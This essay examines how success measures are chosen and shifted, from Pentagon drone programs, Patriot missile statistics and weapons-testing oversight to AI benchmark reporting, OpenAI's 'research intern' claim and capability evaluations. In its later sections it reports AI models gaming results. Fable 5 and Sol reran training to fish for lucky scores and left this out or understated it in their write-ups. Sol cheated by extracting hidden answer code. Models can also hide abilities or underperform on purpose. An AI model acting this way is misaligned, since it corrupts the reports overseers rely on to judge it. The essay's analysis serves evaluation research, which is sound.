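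Hicks has since written a history of the initiative, *Move Fast and Scale*, with her former speechwriter (Hicks and Sherman, 2026). They write that they cannot say whether industry delivered enough by the end of August 2025, and that the goal may have been met in the months since. If the drones on contract arrived, Replicator may well have reached its number late, which is a much smaller failure than never reaching it.

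People give several reasons for the delay. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. Sources told The Washington Times that some suppliers had only prototypes to offer, that wildfires in California may have interrupted production, and that the incoming Trump administration gave a Biden-era project low priority.

Replicator's supporters also argue that fielding drones was never its only goal, and that it succeeded at the more important one of changing how the Pentagon buys equipment. The initiative had this goal from the start. Hicks and Sherman quote a charter from the day of the announcement, which said the initiative would serve as "a pathway for identifying and solving for key systemic barriers". They also report that the Replicator team confirmed what commanders needed and chose systems to meet those needs between September and December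 2023, a process that normally takes the Pentagon one to two years. Units received the first systems the following May. By November 2024 more than 30 companies had contracts, and three-quarters of those were not traditional defense contractors.

It is less clear whether the reform lasted. Doug Beck, who led DIU until August 2025, told The Washington Times that Hegseth's plans to overhaul purchasing were taking the transformation "to the next level". In response, the Pentagon told the newspaper a few days later that Replicator had not been the template for those plans. It called Replicator one of many examples of the department going around the existing system, and said the new reforms would make such workarounds unnecessary. Both sides have a motive, since Beck would like credit and a new administration would rather not give it. But if Replicator was meant to change the whole department,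 the Pentagon's denial is evidence against its success. Even if it did succeed at reform, it could still have missed its goal of delivering drones, because faster purchasing doesn't give units more drones until the purchases arrive.

In the same statement, the Pentagon confirmed that the entire Replicator portfolio had moved from DIU to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) within Special Operations Command. Some insiders told The Washington Times that the plan had always been to transfer the portfolio out of DIU. Others feared that the other services would lose access to the work. A transfer makes a program harder to judge, because the new office can set its own goals and need not account for the old ones.

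In July 2026 the Pentagon reorganised its drone work again (Scanlon (2026), *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a target date of October 1, 2027 (Vincent (2026), *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under a November 30 memo, the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by January 7 and reach "initial operational capability" by the October date (Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). That phrase here describes a headquarters, so the command could meet its deadline without adding a working drone. Neither of Vincent's articles mentions Replicator or DAWG. Three years after the original announcement, the public still has no final count.

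Public evidence supports the claims that Replicator delivered at least hundreds of systems, ordered thousands, and chose them unusually fast, but none of these claims concerns reliability. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) examined whether the first batch could meet the needs of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, but it is classified, and the office has released no redacted version. The Congressional Research Service lists range and bad weather among the open questions. It is reasonable to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret from China, but officials who withhold the evidence can't expect the public to treat "proven" as a claim about reliability.

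The Drone Dominance Program, Replicator's successor in buying small drones, discloses more information. The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 drones by 2027 under the program and holds contests to decide which to buy. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that it ordered about 30,000 after the first contest and plans to buy about 60,000 after the second. Together, these make up to 45% of the goal, but they are orders and plans, not drones in use. Hegseth wants much more money for such systems, $50 billion according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*.

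In the second contest, military operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models. DIU announced that all 11 models evaluated at long distance reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of drones in the first contest had reached 10. Tying purchases to test flights is a large improvement on counting orders alone, and the results look like real progress, but the two figures may not be comparable, because a model that reached 15 kilometres once and crashed on its other flights could still be one of the 11. A success rate per flight would be more useful, though a rate measured in Colorado, where the contest took place, would not apply to a storm over the Taiwan Strait.

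### Strategic Computing and the staged demonstration

The Pentagon had judged machine autonomy by demonstrations long before this. In 1983 its research agency, DARPA, published a plan called *Strategic Computing*, and over the next ten years it spent about $1 billion on faster chips, new kinds of computer and AI. Three military applications were meant to show that the research was producing useful results. The Army's was an Autonomous Land Vehicle, which would plan its own route across open country, avoid obstacles and travel at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The Air Force's was the Pilot's Associate, a set of programs that would do the work of a crew for the pilot of a single-seat fighter. They would monitor the aircraft's systems, assess threats, suggest tactics and talk with the pilot. The Navy's was a system to help manage battles.

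Martin Marietta tested the land vehicle, an eight-wheeled machine, near Denver. At its first public demonstration, in May 1985, it followed about a kilometre of road at roughly 3 kilometres an hour. By 1987 it could reach about 20 kilometres an hour on a test road and had crossed short stretches of rough ground at walking pace. These results were impressive for the time, but the software found the road largely by its colour, so shadows, mud or a change in the sunlight could confuse it.

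A demonstration is evidence about the conditions in which it took place, and often weak evidence even about those. If a vehicle completes one run, its true failure rate could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. Ten successful runs out of ten lower that limit only to 26%. Both figures assume that nobody picked the runs, but engineers who have invited generals to watch will naturally choose a road and a time of day that suit the vehicle. They aren't cheating, since the purpose is to show that something is possible, but the Army can learn little from the results about how the vehicle would perform on a muddy track in the evening.

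The Pilot's Associate had a similar history. Early demonstrations ran slower than real time, too slow to help in a dogfight. Lockheed's later version kept up with pilots in a simulator. That result supports the claim that the software could give timely advice on simulated missions of the kind its designers had prepared for. The complete system never flew in a fighter, so the program produced no evidence about how the software would perform with real sensors or against an unpredictable enemy.

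DARPA changed its aims in stages. It came to treat the land vehicle as a test bed for computer vision research, then ended the project before the end of the 1980s. After new managers took over its computing office in 1987, the agency moved money from applied AI to very fast parallel computers. In the early 1990s a federal program for high-performance computing absorbed much of that work, and by 1993 Strategic Computing had disappeared from the budget.

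Defenders of the program usually say it built a lasting technology base. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman largely accept this in their history of the program, *Strategic Computing* (2002). They conclude that it never achieved machine intelligence but fostered significant technical successes. Its funding advanced parallel computing, speech recognition, and Carnegie Mellon University's research on self-driving. In 1995, engineers at the university had a minivan steer itself for 98% of a trip across the United States while they worked the brakes and accelerator.

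This defence is better than it may sound, because the 1983 plan included a technology base among its aims. A research agency that hit every target would probably be setting easy ones. But nobody had defined what would count as a technology base or set a deadline for it, so it is hard to imagine a result that would have counted as failure. No one knows how much of the later progress would have happened without the program. The 1995 minivan is not evidence that DARPA delivered the vehicle it promised the Army, just as faster purchasing under Replicator is not evidence about its drones.

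### What a Patriot "intercept" meant

War shows how a system performs in the field, but someone still has to decide what counts as a success. In the 1991 Gulf War, American crews used Patriot missiles against the Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Patriot was highly automated, though it was not an AI system. On February 15, President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Patriot factory that the missiles had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they engaged, or 98%.

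Most listeners probably took "intercepted" to mean that the Scud had been destroyed. At a congressional hearing the following year, an Army general said it meant that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. By then the Army was giving lower figures for actual success. It first estimated 80% in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel, then reduced these to about 70% and 40% in April 1992.

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), reviewed the evidence from each engagement and reported their findings in September 1992. They found the strongest evidence of a destroyed or disabled warhead, such as recovered debris or radar data showing damage, in only about 9% of engagements. The Army claimed high confidence that the warhead had been destroyed or disabled in about 25%. For the engagements that made up the difference, records showed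 that a Patriot had come close to a Scud but not what its explosion did, and a Patriot could detonate too far away to destroy the warhead.

| Measure | Share of engagements |
|---|---|
| Paths crossed ("intercepted"), Bush in February 1991 | 98% |
| Army's revised estimate, Saudi Arabia | About 70% |
| Army's revised estimate, Israel | About 40% |
| Army's high-confidence cases | About 25% |
| Strongest evidence of a warhead kill, GAO | About 9% |

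People who quote the 9% as Patriot's success rate repeat the original mistake in the other direction. The auditors titled their report *Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed*, and the engagements with missing data could include successes as well as misses. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied news footage and argued that the true rate might be close to zero. The evidence still supports the claim that Patriots probably destroyed some warheads, but it doesn't support any particular success rate.

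Ten days after Bush's speech, a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery covering the area never fired. In another 1992 report, GAO traced the failure to a small timekeeping error in the software that grew the longer the system ran. After more than 100 hours of running, the battery's clock was off by about a third of a second, enough for the radar to look for the Scud more than half a kilometre from where it was. The Army had designed Patriot to move often and run for much shorter periods, mainly against aircraft. Even a perfect record in those conditions would not have shown whether the system still worked after 100 hours. Counting crossed paths could not have exposed the fault either, because the battery didn't launch a missile.

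### Resetting the baseline

The Army never formally redefined "intercept", but the Pentagon has an official way to change what a program has to achieve. Each major weapons program has a baseline, a document that sets its required performance, cost and schedule. When a program runs into trouble, officials can approve a new baseline and measure its progress from there. This is often sensible, because a schedule everybody knows is impossible doesn't help in managing a program, and a requirement may turn out to be pointless. A new baseline also leaves a record, so it can be a fully open revision.

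Repeatedly resetting a program's cost baseline can hide a large overrun. The Nunn-McCurdy Act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress if a program's cost per unit rises at least 15% above its current baseline. Suppose a drone starts at $100,000 and its cost rises to $114,000, then $129,000, then $145,000, with a new baseline after each increase. No increase reaches 15%, but the drone now costs 45% more than originally planned. Congress closed this gap in 2006 by adding a second test, a 30% rise above the original baseline. A program risks cancellation if its unit cost rises at least 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original, but if the secretary of defense certifies that it should continue, even the original baseline can change.

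Resetting a program's baseline can hide earlier cost growth. GAO reports give the F-35 fighter's expected cost as $81 million per aircraft in the 2001 baseline and $161 million in the 2012 baseline. An official who says that costs have been stable "since the baseline" may be right about the period after 2012 but leaves out the earlier doubling.

The act's limits apply only to cost, but resetting required performance matters more for reliability. In its report for 2012, the Pentagon's testing office noted that the F-35 program intended to reduce the sustained turn required of the Air Force version from 5.3 g to 4.6 g (g is the force of gravity). It also intended to allow eight more seconds to accelerate from 0.8 to 1.2 times the speed of sound. If someone later said the aircraft "meets its requirement", that would be true only of the new figures. The testing office published the old figures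 beside the new ones, so a pilot or a member of Congress could see the difference.

Replicator needed no such reset. Hicks and Sherman explain that it was neither a new program nor a new office, and that most of its money went through the military services' existing budget lines. This helped it move fast, but it also means that Replicator as a whole apparently had no baseline to breach and no document in which officials would have had to record a change of goal.

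### Testing autonomous weapons, and retesting them

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, deals directly with changes to weapons that have some autonomy. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

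The developer has to verify and validate the hardware and software, and then test the weapon in realistic conditions to show that it works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. It must also be robust enough to minimize failures and the damage they do.

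After the first operational tests, engineers must put any modified software through regression testing, which repeats old tests to check that the changes haven't broken critical safety features. They must also identify and test every new state in which the weapon can operate. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the risks are fundamentally different.

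This covers several ways a safety claim can go out of date. If a drone approved for open sea moves to a crowded harbour, or a software update lets a group of drones divide up targets among themselves, the old test record isn't enough. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate, so two programs could both comply while accepting very different risks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, and some weapons, such as certain defences against incoming missiles, don't need it.

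The directive will be harder to follow as updates become more frequent. Hegseth wants the new command to let troops and engineers "learn, adapt, and rapidly iterate". Ukraine's experience suggests that this makes military sense, since jamming can make last month's drone useless. But if a team changes a drone's targeting software every two weeks, it needs to be able to retest it that often. Automated regression tests can do much of that, but they are less useful against an enemy countermeasure that nobody has thought of yet.

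In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the directive among the documents that set out the department's commitments on autonomous weapons. The office that checks weapons testing has changed much more. Congress created that office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983 after a series of failures. These included an Army air-defence gun and deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste and abuse. The services run most of the tests, and DOT&E gives an independent opinion on whether a weapon works.

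In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within a week. He said the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. He expected to save $300 million a year. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of these had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the drop does not entirely reflect lost scrutiny. Even so, the office had almost four programs per post, up from about two before the cuts.

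The reorganisation streamlined some processes, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes the auditors' warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a defect the office would have caught before the cuts, but the cuts are recent, so such a case might not have come to light yet.

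In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies are helping to lower the military's standards for risk. Speed can save lives. Hicks and Sherman cite the armoured trucks that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan, testing them while building them. Casualties among troops riding in them were about 75% lower than in Humvees. But that program used proven technology, and people could judge it by casualties, which it was meant to reduce. Autonomous weapons are newer, and in peacetime there are no casualty figures to judge them by.

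The gap in oversight is widest in the Pentagon's "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route that lets programs skip some of the usual steps and falls outside DOT&E's formal mandate. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Its staff warned GAO that the services could use this route and other rapid prototyping to avoid tests that the law requires. The reorganisation also eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies, although it added units for cyber and space. Congress had told the office to report on how the changes had affected its work within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act, but the office had not done so by May 2026.

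## Defining and choosing the measures in AI companies' capability reports

AI companies mostly choose the tests for their own products. A company launching a model may have dozens of results, and it decides which ones to put first in the announcement. That choice can change what customers and regulators think the model can do.

The choice of benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, can affect how far ahead a model appears. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* compares Anthropic's Fable 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on two measures. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Fable 5 solved 80.3% of the problems and GPT-5.5 Pro solved 58.6%. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, they scored 161 and 159. Fable 5's lead looks much larger on SWE-Bench Pro, though the gaps aren't directly comparable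 because the scales differ.

A company can also leave out some of a benchmark's problems. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 problems, after omitting 23 that would not run on its computers. OpenAI disclosed the omission and calculated that counting all 23 as failures would lower the score to 52.1%.

A benchmark score depends on how many attempts the model gets. In May 2025 Anthropic gave two scores for Claude Sonnet 4 on the same benchmark. The model solved 72.7% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 80.2% when it made several attempts and another model picked the best. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in five will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. This helps a mathematician who can use a proof checker to find the correct attempt, but not a patient who gets ten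 different diagnoses and can't tell which is right. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI led its June 2026 launch with a test of command-line work, on which Sol alone scored 88.8 and the older GPT-5.5 scored 88.0. Sol also has an "ultra mode" that delegates work, so readers need to know which mode was used for a score.

Settings that sound trivial can have larger effects. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it was allowed to keep its private reasoning and condense older moves. The official test software had discarded that reasoning after every move and eventually dropped older moves from the model's memory. The official score is fairer for comparing models tested under the same rules,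 but the higher score is closer to what Sol can do.

Finally, the company chooses a comparison. Tesla's supervised cars, for example, look far safer beside the average American driver than beside manually driven Teslas.

### Selection and denominators

Suppose a company compares a new model with its old one on ten benchmarks, and the new model is actually no better. If each benchmark has a 5% chance of showing a convincing improvement by luck, and the benchmarks are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. With 20 benchmarks, it is 64%. Real benchmarks often overlap, which usually makes the chance smaller. Readers can correct for lucky results by asking for stronger evidence from each benchmark, with about a 0.5% chance of a lucky result instead of 5%, but only if they know that the company ran ten and not just the one it reported.

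A list of achievements also needs a count of attempts. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company took down three of the manuscripts (0.4%) over a sign error.

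The model's progress on 372 problems is still more than any human mathematician has achieved in one release. But those are about 9% of the problems on OpenAI's list, so a mathematician with similar problems can expect progress from only about one prompt in ten. The 372 includes partial progress as well as full solutions, so the model solved fewer than 9% outright. More attempts at each problem might have raised that share.

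Companies often report successes without giving the total number of attempts. OpenAI warned that the case studies in its earlier collection of scientific work with GPT-5 were "not a systematic sample". METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes, which makes them hard to generalise from.

Suppose two companies each announce that their AI system has written two papers accepted at conferences. If one company submitted four papers and the other submitted 40, the first system succeeded half the time and the second one time in 20, but the announcements could be identical. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) avoids this problem by describing all four attempts to have AI agents write a machine-learning paper unaided. Three failed before completion, and a venue that required AI authors accepted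 the fourth.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Benchmarks can also become less useful over time. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software developers checked that its 500 problems were solvable and that the tests graded them fairly. The company stopped using it in February 2026, after finding that models had seen some of the problems in training. It had also audited 138 problems that its models often failed and found that about 59% had flawed tests or descriptions, so a correct solution could still fail.

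Those flaws affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives a score of 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. To reach that score, the model must have passed at least 51 or so of the 82 flawed problems. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May that the benchmark was effectively saturated but still a reliable proxy for coding ability. That is plausible for the broad trend, since models have become far better programmers, but a score above 90% is weak evidence of how far one model is ahead of the others.

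When OpenAI retired its benchmark, it explained why, left the old scores in place and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI does not seem to have chosen SWE-bench Pro to favor its own models, since Anthropic's Fable 5 later beat GPT-5.5 Pro on it by almost 22 points.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

A company has the most freedom to choose its measure when it announces a goal first and defines it later. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026, a reprint of an Engadget article). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our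 measurements", and defined it.

| When | Source | Description | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman on a livestream | "An intern-level AI research assistant" | Unstated, but an assistant has someone to assist |
| Spring 2026 | A press summary | A system for "autonomously running research experiments", analysing data and making small discoveries | Apparently small |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's announcement | A system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Directs the work |

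The spring wording comes from AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, which summarises Altman's promise and an MIT Technology Review article. The wording may be more ambitious than anything OpenAI promised.

The target arguably narrowed, because "automated" suggests a system that works alone and the final definition has a person directing it. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points to three qualifiers: the tasks are well defined, a human steers, and the work takes days instead of months. But human interns also get well-defined tasks and a supervisor, and few can do in a summer what takes a skilled researcher a few days. On that reading, OpenAI's definition is what most people would have meant by "intern".

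Altman's original words don't settle the matter, because they specified neither the human's role nor a success rate. This supports the other criticism in Gear Live, that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the results and graded itself. Fortune (2026) likewise specified that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics". If the company had published its definition in October 2025, outsiders could have tested the system against it. They could still do this for the 2028 goal if OpenAI now said what an "automated AI researcher" must do.

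Most of OpenAI's published evidence concerns how much its researchers use agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, although OpenAI notes that its supply of computing had also grown. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many people they could replace. Eight hours that an agent spends on a dead end count as a full workday.

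OpenAI's figures on success are closer to the definition. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose from January to July. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. That is consistent with "under human direction", but those tasks would take a person at most a day, and the post's text gives no success rate for tasks of a few days.

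OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 tasks, of which 400 succeed, 200 fail and 400 have an uncertain outcome. The success rate is 67% if the uncertain tasks are excluded, but could be from 40% to 80% if they are counted. OpenAI said it excluded these tasks, but readers would also need to know how many there were.

The company released more results in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A research group that mainly needs its training runs watched overnight would get much more from these agents than it would expect from the 46% figure.

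### What outside tests found

Two outside groups have tested whether AI models can do research without a person in charge, a harder task than the intern's. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 hours each on graphics processors and told them to invent a new way of improving a model after its initial training. It compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

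On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and some of the gain came from outside the scope of the task. Epoch adjusted for both and put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, contrary to its write-up.

Fable 5 and Sol had both inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. If luck makes the scores of such runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points too high. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Two newer models had probably seen the human method in training. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the best score by partly rebuilding that method, but neither fully matched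 the original.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a less predictable kind of task. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and web access. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission and rejected both attempts, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6.

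The agents did all the engineering without help, so programming ability doesn't explain their failure. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and tested others on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. Their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that authors might prefer their own approach to a question and mark an AI's paper harshly. Poor supporting software could also have held the agents back, but when the team reran one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in its maker's own software, Codex, they saw nearly all the same failures. According to R&D World, this agent had the opposite trouble with money, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with about 100 hours left that it could not use.

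These results don't refute OpenAI's announcement, because its definition covers well-defined tasks directed by a person. Kirgis and colleagues deliberately chose open-ended questions and had no person directing the models, which also dated from before September. The results are more relevant to the 2028 goal, but the two studies include only three papers between them, too few to show how often a current model would succeed.

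Other tests show the same split between tasks that a computer can check and tasks that need judgement. Prime Intellect had agents improve a training method against a fixed score, without internet access, and the winning ingredients all resembled existing ideas. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models continue to improve quickly on checkable tasks, but that when models designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

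An AI system can speed up research a great deal without being able to do it alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this speed-up from inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings. Capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the increase. The assessors were independent and could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, even though METR itself is unsure how to interpret the evidence.

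### Artificial general intelligence, and critics who raise the bar

The industry's largest goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has several definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profit. A very popular chatbot could earn that much without outperforming humans at most jobs. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer decide on its own that it had reached AGI.

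Researchers' definitions differ just as much. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, requires a system at its lowest AGI level, "emerging", to match an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks, and places ChatGPT at that level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, requires the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and gives the more capable GPT-5 a score of a little under 60%. So a promise to take some precaution "before AGI" could already be overdue or years from applying, depending on the definition. AI companies' safety policies mostly avoid the term and name specific dangerous abilities instead.

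Critics of AI also move the goal, usually in the other direction. For decades people treated the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation, as a distant milestone. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations, more often than they chose the real people. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes the popular version of the milestone as "whooshing by" while daily life carried on. Many people now dismiss the test as measuring only mimicry.

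Changing a measure after a system passes it may be right, because passing a test sometimes reveals that it never measured what people cared about. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion and could do nothing but play chess, so it made sense to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. The makers of ARC-AGI have been open about making their test harder, by numbering each version and keeping the old scores.

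It is different when someone says machines will never do something and then, once they do it, says it never mattered. A critic who doubted in 2020 that AI would solve open mathematics problems should now say she was wrong, even if she has good reasons to ask for more. Otherwise people hear after every success that nothing important has happened, and they may underestimate systems that are becoming dangerous.

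Harder tests can also record progress. In an earlier experiment at Epoch AI, models failed all of a researcher's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger set of the organisation's real work, on which the two leading models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models still did not meet the standard for an Epoch employee. It is fair to say either that models went from nothing to about two-thirds or that none meets Epoch's standard, but a reader needs both facts.

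### Claims that a model cannot do something

A company can prove that a model has a skill by showing it succeed under fair conditions, but to prove that the model lacks the skill, the company has to know the best performance anyone could get out of it. The inability argument, that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause serious harm, requires this second kind of proof.

Call the model's measured performance S and its best possible performance B. If the model hasn't cheated or memorised the answers, S is no higher than B. When S is above a dangerous level, B is too. But when S is below that level, B could be on either side of it. A lazy test, an unlucky choice of benchmark or a poor setting lowers S without changing B, and so makes a dangerous model look safe. An exaggerated report of the same ability errs the other way, and leads the company to add safeguards that the model doesn't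 need. That wastes money but leaves nobody less protected. (Exaggeration is dangerous when the ability is protective, such as spotting another model's attacks.)

For example, suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task on 2% of attempts. A tester who tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who can recognise a good answer and tries 200 times has a 98% chance of getting at least one.

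Giving a model more attempts is only part of trying hard to find out what it can do. Changing two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 13.3%, so it would have been wrong to infer from the lower score that Sol couldn't play such games. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Davidson and colleagues, reviewed techniques such as better prompts, tools and extra training on a narrow task. Most of them improved performance as much as using more than five times the computing in the original training would have, typically for less than 1% of the cost.

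A model might also hold back, either because its maker trained it to refuse or because it has recognised that it is being tested. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the ability without the password. A tester who only wrote prompts might have missed it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes another check, in which an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning and helped the testers conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

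METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it can be, even for experienced testers, to judge that a model is unable to do something. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, so METR (2026) published three estimates from the same runs.

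| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for deciding whether a customer can rely on the model. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so the 11.3-hour figure may be too low to support a claim that the model lacks a capability. The 270-hour figure is probably too high, because exploiting a bug in a test doesn't show that the model can do the work. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

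METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed two weeks later and stated that Sol did not reach even the lower of the company's two thresholds for self-improvement. METR's conclusion is reasonable, and later tests by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues are consistent with it, but the 11.3-hour figure should not be cited as proof. METR discloses that OpenAI had the right to review its post and block conclusions that relied on confidential information, but says the review changed none of them.

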